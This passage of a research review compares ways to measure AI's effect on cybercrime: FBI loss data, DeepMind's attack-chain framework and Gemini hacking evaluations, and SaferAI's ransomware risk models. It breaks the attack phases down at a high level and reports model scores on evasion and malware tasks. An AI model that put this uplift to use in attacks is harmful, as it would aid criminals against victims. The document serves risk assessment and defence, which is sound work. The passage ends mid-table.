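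Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up the 2024 figures to check their own estimate. For 2025, the same method gives global direct losses of about $88 billion if victims report 90% of losses and about $790 billion if they report 10%. GovAI estimates direct losses, excluding response and defence, at about $275 billion. The scaled-up figure would match that estimate if victims reported a little under 30% of losses by value, which is plausible because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it.

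### Which attack types cost the most

GovAI doesn't divide its $500 billion estimate among attack types, so the FBI's figures are the best available guide to the breakdown. The table shows the largest categories and smaller ones that matter for comparing cyberattacks.

| Crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
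| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $925 million | $2.13 billion |
| Theft of personal data | 67,456 | $744 million | $1.31 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $653 million | $929 million |
| Impersonating government | 32,424 | $394 million | $798 million |
| Data breaches at organisations | 3,963 | $534 million | $435 million |
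| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $19 million | $216 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $60 million | $32 million |

Investment fraud accounts for by far the largest losses. Most of it involves fake cryptocurrency schemes, in which criminals spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the US Federal Trade Commission also recorded the largest losses for investment scams, at $7.9 billion in 2025.

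Phishing accounts for the most complaints but ranks low by loss. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so when a phishing message leads to a fraudulent payment, it may count the loss under business email compromise instead.

The ransomware figure is far too low, and the FBI calls it "artificially low". It leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with recovery, and some victims report no loss. The 3,611 reported attacks would total about $38 million if each cost as much as the average incident in the British survey, and about $18 billion if each cost as much as IBM's average breach. The higher total would put ransomware above investment fraud. Neither average is specific to ransomware, but the gap between the totals leaves its place in the ranking close to unknown.

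Bank and card fraud may also belong much higher in the ranking. Breen and colleagues found that about 1.1% of American adults lost money to it in a year, with an average loss of $3,546. Nationwide, that comes to 2.9 million victims and $10 billion. In 2025 the FBI received 18,774 complaints of card and cheque fraud, with losses of $283 million. Most victims presumably call their bank instead of the FBI, and some later get a refund. Investment fraud is underreported too, but reporting rates differ enough between crimes to change their order.

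### What a small rise would cost

By the FBI's figures, a 10% rise in investment fraud would add $865 million a year to losses. That is more than the combined increase if data breaches at organisations doubled ($435 million) and ransomware losses grew tenfold ($291 million).

This is the best argument for ranking by present losses. A study limited to dramatic new abilities could miss a model that made existing scams slightly more productive. A 2% rise in global losses of $500 billion a year would add $10 billion, as much as the high estimates for the WannaCry worm of 2017. But the ransomware part of the comparison depends on the $32 million baseline being accurate. If the baseline were $18 billion instead, a 10% rise in ransomware losses would add $1.8 billion, about twice as much as the same rise in investment fraud.

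### What present losses miss

Rare disasters hardly appear in yearly loss figures, and the FBI has no category for worms or for sabotage of infrastructure. A ranking by present losses would put these types of attack last, whatever their expected harm.

Espionage is almost as hard to see. GovAI's definition covers spying by states, but its exclusions leave little besides cleanup costs, and victims can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, Chinese state hackers kept access to some American networks for up to five years before anyone discovered them.

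The FBI's and GovAI's figures also leave out harm to people. Healthcare was one of the three critical sectors hit hardest by the most common ransomware in 2025, but the figures don't count delayed operations. They don't count the suffering of people whom gangs force to work in scam centres either. The UN estimates that there are about 120,000 such people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. Lukosiute and colleagues note that AI could reduce the demand for forced labour by replacing these workers, or increase it by making each of them more profitable.

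Most importantly, present losses don't show where AI adds the most harm. The FBI now labels complaints that mention AI, and in 2025 these accounted for $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Of that, $632 million came from investment fraud and none came from ransomware. These figures are a poor measure of the harm AI adds, because many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and the figures include the whole loss, even what the scammer would have stolen without AI.

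Trends in losses don't show how much harm AI adds either. From 2023 to 2025, reported losses from investment fraud grew by 89% and those from business email compromise by only 3%, although AI can write convincing messages for both. Changes in cryptocurrency use, policing or reporting could explain the difference. Total reported losses rose by 26% in a single year, but how much of that was due to AI is unknown.

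Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on total losses are too poor to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI, even in hindsight. They propose instead tracking a representative set of attacks, weighted by each one's share of total damage. Researchers would look for signs that criminals had adopted AI for each attack, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom scam operations hire. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then use these signs to judge whether damage from a type of crime had risen by, for example, 20%.

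## Google DeepMind's seven attack chains and the steps AI makes cheaper

Loss figures show which crimes cost the most, but not which ones AI is changing. Google DeepMind instead started from records of attackers trying to use AI, and asked which parts of an attack could take fewer resources with AI. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) summarises the resulting framework for a general audience. The two versions of DeepMind's technical paper on the framework describe the tests differently.

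### What the 12,000 records can show

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across 20 countries. According to the first version of the paper, DeepMind's sources included a study of how known hacking groups, some state-sponsored, used Google's model, Gemini. The groups asked it about published software flaws and the staff of organisations they were targeting. They also used it to write malicious scripts, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive and automate copying data from email accounts they had broken into.

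Records like these show where attackers think AI is useful, but not how much harm it adds. Many of the attempts may have failed. Flynn and colleagues call them attempts, although the second version's abstract calls them instances of "AI involvement in cyber incidents", which sounds like completed attacks. The records also don't show what the same hackers would have done without AI. Someone who asks Gemini about a published flaw could often have found the answer with a search engine.

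Google also knows far more about how people use its own products than about how they use anyone else's. A hacker who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with Google. And counting requests gives each one the same weight, although hundreds of questions about routine scripts may matter less than one that leads to an unknown flaw in widely used software.

### How DeepMind chose the seven types

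DeepMind also consulted security experts, a database of major cyber incidents, intelligence from Google's security company Mandiant, and public reports by other companies. The first version gives three criteria for choosing attack types from this material:

- Prevalence: how often the type appears in real incidents.
- Severity: financial loss, disruption of services, damage to reputation and the sensitivity of any exposed data.
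- Likelihood of benefiting from AI: whether the attack has stages that have depended on human ingenuity, slow manual work or specialised skills.

These criteria correspond roughly to the number of attempts, the damage per success and uplift. DeepMind used them to make a shortlist and did not multiply them into an estimate of added harm, so the seven types are not ranked. The third criterion also depends on a forecast. If DeepMind wrongly expected AI to be of little use for some type of attack, it would have left that type off the list, and the later tests would never reveal the mistake.

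The table gives six of the types and the steps that DeepMind considered costly for the attacker.

| Type | What the attacker does | Costly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Deceives people into giving up access or money, or opening a harmful file | Researching the target, preparing the malicious link or file, delivering it |
| Malware | Runs malicious software, such as ransomware or a worm, on the victim's machines | Writing the program, avoiding detection, spreading it, keeping it in place |
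| Denial of service | Overwhelms a website or network with traffic | Generating enough traffic, getting past protection, staying anonymous |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts messages between two parties and may alter them | Getting between the two parties, dealing with encryption, avoiding notice |
| SQL injection | Slips commands to a website's database into the data that the site accepts from visitors | Finding a vulnerable site, getting past its filters |
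| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about | Finding the flaw, making the attack reliable, striking before a repair |

The seventh type is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a trusted website and the code runs in visitors' browsers. The paper's first version leaves it out of both its description of the types and its chart of where AI could cut costs.

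### Finding the bottlenecks

DeepMind's analysis divides each attack into seven phases, adapted from the "cyber kill chain" of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious tool or message (weaponisation), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses it to break in (exploitation), secures continued access (installation), directs the compromised machines (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something (actions on objectives).

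The next step is to estimate how much time, money and skill each phase takes, and to select for testing the phases that take a lot now but could plausibly take far less with AI. For these phases, DeepMind proposes tests that measure how long the work takes with AI, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the work against other targets. An analyst would then combine the results into a single "cost differential score" for the AI model, perhaps giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

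Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a later attempt to estimate the costs. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, it asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. Multiplying each phase's cost by that share and adding the results gives a rough total saving. With so few experts per attack, one person's guess could decide which phase looks like the bottleneck.

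### Phishing as an example

For phishing, DeepMind expected AI to collect public information about possible victims, write convincing emails and fake websites, and tailor the approach to each person. The following hours are invented and describe one attempt by a small gang to divert a company's payment.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the company and its staff | 6 | 0.6 |
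| Preparing the message and fake website | 2 | 0.5 |
| Delivering the message | 1 | 1 |
| Using the stolen password to get into the company's email | 3 | 3 |
| Diverting the payment and laundering the money | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 13.1 |

AI cuts the time spent on research by 90% and on preparation by 75%, but the whole attack takes only about 35% less time, so the gang can make 53% more attempts in the same period. Even if research and preparation took no time, the other steps would still take 12 hours, which limits the increase to 67%. The share of the gang's time spent laundering and diverting money rises from 40% to 61%.

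An analyst following DeepMind's method would test models on research and message-writing, because AI saves attackers the most effort there, and advise defenders to expect better-informed and more convincing messages. Some of DeepMind's own tests involved gathering public information, but none measured whether the model could deceive a person, which phishing depends on. SaferAI later found the same gap in other benchmarks it reviewed.

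### The tests of early 2025 and what came after

The first version of the paper presents 50 new challenges, which DeepMind developed with outside organisations. The second version's abstract refers instead to externally developed evaluations, which could be the same tests. The scores below are from the first version.

DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of challenges. In each one, the model had at most 30 commands to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. Some challenges required it to find and exploit a flaw, others to complete a task without triggering security software, and others to work through a simulated network of several machines.

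The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It solved both of the trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (The paper's list of solved challenges nevertheless includes a hard one with a 10% success rate, so one of these figures must be wrong.) The results also varied by skill:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
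|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and covering tracks | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

DeepMind concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or significantly help with a high-impact one. The model often made small mistakes in long series of commands or kept trying variants of the same generic approach.

DeepMind also argued that existing evaluations had neglected evasion and persistence, where AI might help attackers a great deal. The 40% score is weak evidence that AI would help this much, because the challenges were not equally difficult across skills. DeepMind notes that the evasion tasks usually needed shorter sequences of precise commands. In some of them, the model could also see how the detection system worked. On one such task it succeeded in 50% of attempts, but in only 5% when it could not see the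 detection method. Real attackers often lack that information.

These scores are now out of date. By November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. The comparison with Gemini 2.0 is not exact, because the newer models could search the web and Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of up to 200 attempts succeeded. Still, within a year the hard challenges had become almost useless for telling strong models apart.

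Google prepared 13 harder challenges that covered all seven attack chains and required the model to complete several stages in a row. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google judged it to be below the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model could be good at nearly all the separate bottleneck tasks and still fail at a whole attack. The result is a year old, so it doesn't establish a limit on current models.

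### What DeepMind advises defenders to do

The first version recommends that organisations compare their defences with AI's strengths in each phase of an attack to find gaps. Because of the evasion scores, it emphasises the later phases, when an intruder is already inside and trying to stay hidden. It also suggests that red teams, the specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission, imitate hackers who use AI. For AI developers, it recommends safeguards such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring for misuse.

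The most useful way to set priorities is to judge each defence by how much work it adds for the attacker. In the phishing example, a filter that forced the gang to rewrite its messages would add little, because AI has made writing easy. A rule that staff must phone a supplier before changing its bank details would add work at a stage where AI hasn't saved the gang any.

### Attacks and techniques on the same list

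Murray and colleagues used DeepMind's seven types as a starting point for their own scenarios but objected that the list doesn't capture the full sequence of an attack. Denial of service can be a complete attack, but phishing is often only one step. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are techniques for exploiting a website, and attackers can use a zero-day flaw for espionage, theft or sabotage.

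DeepMind's examples show how much the types overlap. DeepMind lists a ransomware attack on the American lender LoanDepot under phishing, but WannaCry, also ransomware, under malware. It lists Stuxnet under zero-day attacks, although Stuxnet was also a worm and an act of sabotage.

This has little effect on testing, because a test of whether a model can exploit a database is useful whatever the attacker plans to do next. But it makes ranking much harder, because the loss from one data theft could count under both SQL injection and malware. Google's later study of costs avoided much of this double counting by using complete attacks, including targeted ransomware, espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure.

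### Why a cheaper step may add few attacks

A more basic objection is that making one step easier does little if another step still limits the number of attacks. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* makes this argument and applies it to DeepMind's work. It praises the data and rigour, but notes that the framework leaves out skills such as money laundering and doesn't consider how attackers and defenders would adapt.

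Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some type each week. If more attacks would be profitable, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. One possibility is that a step gets much harder as they do more of it, for example because they run out of vulnerable targets. The institute calls this a rate-limiting step. The other is a "thermostatic effect", a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as a police crackdown. The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if three conditions hold:

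- The advance helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important thermostatic effect is at work.
- The advance doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

The invented gang shows why the first condition is so strict. If its money launderers could handle only ten payments a month, and it already stole that many, AI that instantly wrote perfect emails would not increase the total. An analyst who simply multiplies the chances of success at each step would miss this, because in that calculation an improvement at any step raises the total at least a little.

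The second condition covers retaliation. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. States may hold back because their own systems are vulnerable too. Attackers can also use up their opportunities. One member of the institute's expert panel said ransomware groups rush to use a cheap new exploit and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. But fear of retaliation doesn't restrain everyone equally. A state already at war may have little to lose, and AI could give advanced capabilities to small groups that don't care about the consequences.

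The third condition concerns defenders' gains, which depend heavily on timing. A tool that finds flaws favours defenders if they use it before releasing their software, but it can favour attackers once the software is in use, because organisations need time to test and install fixes. Golden Gate Institute for AI therefore expects rapid progress in AI to help attackers, at least until the pace slows.

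The institute applied its method to two of DeepMind's types. It expected little growth in denial-of-service attacks that simply flood a network, because AI would not greatly increase the number of easily hijacked computers or profitable, unprotected targets. It did expect growth in attacks that imitate real visitors to a website, because AI can adapt them to each site. It also expected AI agents to increase targeted phishing of large numbers of people, especially scams that need long conversations. It thought scams against a few valuable individuals might not increase, because the number of such people is limited.

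These forecasts rest on reasoning and expert opinion, not measured rates of attack. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* is, by its own account, an early, partial draft. Its lowest level of AI is roughly as capable as GPT-4, so the capabilities it treats as future may already exist. Its three conditions concern only the number of attacks, though the institute recognises that AI could also improve their quality. It expects this to be especially useful to attackers because better attacks would attract less attention than a surge in attacks.

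### Where the limits lie for criminals

Research on cybercrime suggests that getting paid is often harder than attacking. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies of the spam trade, which found that a handful of banks processed the great majority of purchases. Spammers could replace websites and hosting far more easily than they could replace a bank. Accounts and internet traffic were cheap, but ways of turning an attack into money were scarce and slow to expand.

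AI has also spread unevenly through criminal groups. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found that AI reached the later stages of fraud after delays of roughly 18 and 27 months. It also found that 89 users active across the whole chain produced more than tens of thousands of casual users did combined. This tempers the claim that AI is opening up cybercrime to everyone, at least for fraud.

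*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found almost no discussion of using AI tools to expand denial-of-service attacks or ransomware. It did find signs of saturation, with some romance scammers complaining that they were losing victims to AI chatbots. However, capable groups may not discuss their methods where researchers can read them, and the study appeared in March, before the stronger models released later that year.

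There are also reasons to think that AI could loosen these limits. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal who wants money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would bring in $5 from each of 1,000 victims but cost $10,000 to develop. It would lose $5,000, so nobody would attempt it. If AI cut the development cost to $2,000, the attack would make a profit of $3,000, so the saving at this early step would lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. AI might instead search each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to protect, which would improve the step that the spam studies found hardest to expand. If this raised the income per victim to $20, the attack would make a profit of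 $10,000 even at the original development cost.

AI can also increase the supply of targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that many poorly defended organisations have escaped attack mainly because they weren't worth an attacker's time. They become worth attacking once AI does more of the work, so a shortage of targets that limits criminals today may soon ease.

To decide between these possibilities for each attack type, researchers need to know what resources attackers now spend at each step, including laundering, and where AI has begun to change those amounts. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists this kind of bottleneck analysis among the foundations the field has to build.

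## SaferAI's nine attack scenarios: how they were chosen and modelled

To estimate the harm from cheaper attack steps in dollars, an analyst also needs to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much harm each successful attack does. SaferAI's models include all three. Murray and colleagues chose nine attack scenarios, estimated the yearly harm from each without AI, and then estimated how AI of a given ability would change that harm.

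### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI describes an attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the method of attack). It leaves out the victim's defences, because they depend mostly on the target, and the attacker's motive, because it follows from the actor and the vector. The actors are the five levels from OC1 to OC5. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the vectors started as DeepMind's seven attack types. The total of 560 combinations matches five actors times the 16 sectors on the American list times seven vectors.

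Murray and colleagues grouped the sectors into four kinds of target: organisations with money or valuable data, organisations that interest foreign spies, operators of industrial machinery such as power companies, and transport and emergency services. They also replaced DeepMind's types with more complete attacks. They then cut down the list with four rules:

- Historical prevalence: favour attacks that have been common, such as ransomware against companies.
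- Realism: drop combinations that attackers could not manage, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- Expected uplift: keep only scenarios in which AI should noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the range of possible victims.
- Removal of duplicates: drop scenarios that are very similar to others.

Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine the list over several rounds. These are the nine scenarios that remained.

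| Scenario | Attacker | Typical target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Small or medium-sized firm, regional bank | Gets into an email account and changes the payment details on a real invoice |
| 2. Data breach | OC2 | Clinic, law firm, school | Buys stolen login details, copies private data and demands money not to publish it |
| 3. Sale of access | OC2 | Firm with 50–250 employees | Uses phishing to steal login details and sells them to other criminals |
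| 4. Denial of service | OC3 | Bank, retailer, telecoms or internet company | Disrupts a service for hours or days, sometimes for a ransom |
| 5. Small-business ransomware | OC3 | Firm with 75–250 employees | Breaks in through a software flaw, steals data and encrypts files |
| 6. Large-business ransomware | OC3 | Firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same as in scenario 5 |
| 7. Sabotage of small infrastructure | OC4 | Electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Causes local power cuts lasting hours or days |
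| 8. Sabotage of large infrastructure | OC4 | Electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Cuts off power to about a million customers |
| 9. Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons company | Steals designs, using malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Scenarios 5 and 6 form a pair, as do 7 and 8. Each pair models the same attack on a smaller and a larger victim. SaferAI hoped to see from the comparison whether AI would let attackers take on bigger, better-defended targets.

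### What the first cut may have left out

Choosing nine combinations out of 560 is itself a ranking, made by judgement before anyone has estimated any harm. SaferAI ran the later calculations only for the nine it chose, so they can't show whether it wrongly dropped a scenario. The rule about expected uplift also requires a forecast of the uplift that the models are supposed to estimate.

The preference for historically common attacks biases the selection against rare disasters and new kinds of attack, and none of the nine scenarios is a worm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias, giving the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm. They argue that new kinds of attack would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That may have been reasonable for a one-year forecast, but it is a weak reason for leaving worms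 out of a longer-term research programme.

New attacks are also hard to include for a mathematical reason. If no hobbyist currently attacks uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attackers and attempts per attacker are both zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Somebody would have to guess the new numbers outright.

The list also leaves out some established crimes. It has no investment scams against individuals, which caused the largest losses in the FBI's figures for 2025, because every target in the table is an organisation. No scenario covers transport or emergency services, although they are one of SaferAI's four kinds of target. Murray and colleagues recognise that the nine totals therefore can't be added up to give AI's effect on all cybercrime.

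### The model behind each scenario

Each model uses the expected-harm formula, with attempts per year split into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

For the chance of success, SaferAI goes through the 14 ATT&CK tactics and keeps those whose failure would ruin the attack, so their chances multiply:

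P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the step before)

Experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous one worked, because success at one step often makes the next easier. For example, an intruder who already has an administrator's permissions can move between machines more freely than one who doesn't.

Some tactics need special treatment to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. In the ransomware model, gathering information and preparing tools have a 100% chance of success, because a gang that fails at these never launches an attack. If AI improves the preparation, the benefit should appear as a higher chance of success in later steps. The model also has no separate step for avoiding detection, because the difficulty of the other steps already includes it.

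When a step has alternative methods, its chance of success in the model depends on whether the attacker can try them all or must choose one. In the earlier example, a phishing message with a 20% chance and a software flaw with a 10% chance gave 28% together. If trying one rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker, the best chance is the 20% from phishing.

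SaferAI considered mapping every route through one typical network instead. It decided that a single network could not represent the variety of real ones, that data at this level of detail were too sparse, and that experts would have to supply too many estimates. The drawback of the simpler model is that an expert estimating the chance of moving through a victim's network must mentally average over many different networks and all the moves that one attack requires.

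### Small-business ransomware without AI

Murray and colleagues published the full baseline for scenario 5, which shows where the numbers come from. The attacker is a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it gets its ransomware from a larger criminal group in return for a share of the ransoms.

To estimate the number of gangs, SaferAI starts with 700 affiliates worldwide, a guess based on three large ransomware groups with 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones with 50 each. It assumes that about 200 of the 700 are ten-person gangs and that 40% of these attack firms of the right size, which leaves 80. Of those, 40% both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and 29% of these get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten. The estimate ranges from 1 to 40.

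The share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data is especially uncertain. SaferAI took its 40% from one source, while others it cites found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may not have involved encryption, but a share of 90% would raise the number of gangs to about 20 and roughly double the final result.

SaferAI calculated the number of attempts per gang per year in three ways. A gang's working time would allow about 150. Based on the record of successful attacks, the estimate was 350. A gang that wanted one ransom payment a month would need 400. SaferAI settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because it gave most weight to working time.

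The table gives the chances of success at each step.

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution of malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection of data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
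| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the product of all nine probabilities is only 6.4%, or about one success in 16 attempts. This is inconsistent with the estimate of attempts, in which the figures of 350 and 400 both assume a success rate of about 10%. At 6.4%, they would rise to about 550 and 625, above the top of SaferAI's range.

A successful attack costs the victim an average of $650,000 for recovery, including lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, and SaferAI puts the mean payment at $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The total is $815,000, or about $0.8 million. The baseline harm is then:

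10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

SaferAI checked this result against what criminals are known to earn. The model implies ransom income of about $210,000 per gang member before costs. If everyone in the ransomware business earned a similar amount, total payments would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check tests only the ransoms, while recovery makes up 80% of the harm in this scenario. The recovery figure comes from a survey by Sophos, a security company. SaferAI notes that at least some of the survey's questions were about each victim's most significant attack, which would push the average up.

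An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the estimates critically, but it doesn't show that he could have spotted a subtler error.

### How a benchmark score becomes a risk estimate

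SaferAI then connected these factors to something researchers can measure in an AI system, which it calls a key risk indicator. It used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty with the help of a language model.

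For each factor, SaferAI picked several tasks of increasing difficulty. It then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. The experts estimated what the factor would be if attackers had this system, and were free to infer wider abilities from the task. Their answers map benchmark results to risk, and researchers can reuse this mapping whenever a new model appears.

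Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had already tried this with one benchmark and one factor. The factor was the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating and deploying malware, which was 25% without AI. Experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, which allowed 15 minutes per task. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

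The benchmarks are often only weakly related to the factors they were used to estimate. SaferAI used BountyBench for steps such as breaking in, which its tasks resemble. But it used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, so the experts had to judge AI's skill at negotiation from its skill at solving puzzles. SaferAI's reasoning was that some of the puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. A victim's decision to pay depends much more on its backups, finances and policies.

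Real models also don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so SaferAI had to convert their results. On BountyBench, a system based on OpenAI's o3 model found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

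SaferAI's "state of the art" setting combines this result with a Cybench score from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. Murray and colleagues say the setting probably understated what AI could do even then, because BountyBench's public results did not include newer models. The "saturated" setting describes AI that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks.

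### Four numbers, a discussion and a second round

The experts followed the IDEA protocol, a form of Delphi study whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For each factor and difficulty level, an expert gives four numbers:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

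For example, an expert might estimate that a certain AI system would give a gang a 70% chance of breaking in, with a plausible range of 55% to 85%, and be 80% confident in that range. People tend to make their ranges too narrow when someone asks for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. Letting them choose a range and then state their confidence in it reduces this overconfidence.

After the first round, the experts discussed their estimates and reasons in an online meeting led by superforecasters. The meeting was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree. They then made their final estimates separately.

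Experts disagreed about the ransomware scenario in ways that matter for ranking. Some thought that AI could hardly increase the number of gangs, because the main barrier to becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from newcomers. Others thought that gangs could reuse old ransomware code instead of joining such a group, though victims might not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. Experts were also split over whether gangs would attempt more attacks, since AI could save them a great deal of time on technical work, but they might hold back to avoid attracting the police.

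Getting the victim to pay was one of the attack steps that divided the experts most. AI might find more damaging files to threaten victims with, or write better messages for criminals who don't speak the victim's language well. But many companies have fixed policies on ransoms, and police forces have professional negotiators. Hacking benchmarks can't settle these arguments, which are about bottlenecks.

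Collecting expert estimates is slow. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, giving four numbers and a written reason for each. SaferAI reduced the work by not asking about steps with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more, where AI could add little. Even so, only nine of the 43 experts it approached took part, and they covered only this scenario.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each with a background and a typical bias. They included a network defence specialist, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. The model worked through the same kind of question in each role. SaferAI ran only one round because further rounds had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

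Five personas of one language model are a poor substitute for five people, since they share training and probably many blind spots. SaferAI also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario to compare the two groups.

### The same ransomware gang with AI

SaferAI's published table of uplifted values for this scenario lists the simulated experts' most likely values, rounded, for the factors they estimated.

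| Factor | Baseline | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
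| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

SaferAI's baseline table gives a ransom of $165,000, which already allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay. The uplifted ransom figures apparently don't include this adjustment. Comparing $165,000 with the uplifted figure of $627,000 would suggest that AI nearly quadruples ransoms, when the like-for-like increase is about 14%.

Multiplying these values by hand, with the other four steps unchanged, gives a chance of a successful attack of about 10% with state-of-the-art AI and 13% with saturated AI, up from 6.4%. Yearly harm rises from about $100 million to roughly $250 million with state-of-the-art AI and $550 million with saturated AI. The factors in the table each less than double, but they multiply together to raise the harm more than fivefold in the saturated case.

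This calculation assumes that every gang has full use of the AI system. SaferAI left out developers' safeguards because determined attackers could often get around them. It also left out defenders' response because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. Both omissions raise the estimate.

### Combining the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling

Multiplying the most likely values ignores the wide ranges around them. SaferAI's own totals come from Monte Carlo sampling, a way of combining uncertain numbers by repeated random draws. It works as follows:

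1. Turn each expert's four numbers into a curve that shows how likely that expert thinks each value is.
2. Pick one expert at random.
3. Draw one value for each factor from that expert's curves, so that likely values come up more often.
4. Multiply the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm.
5. Repeat many times (100,000 in the case of the ransomware table) and look at the spread of results.

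Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves that person's general outlook. If one expert is pessimistic about everything, their high estimates are combined, and some totals come out very high. Mixing experts within a draw would partly average out these extremes.

Three invented draws show why the results are so lopsided.

| Draw | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
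|---|---|---|---|---|---|
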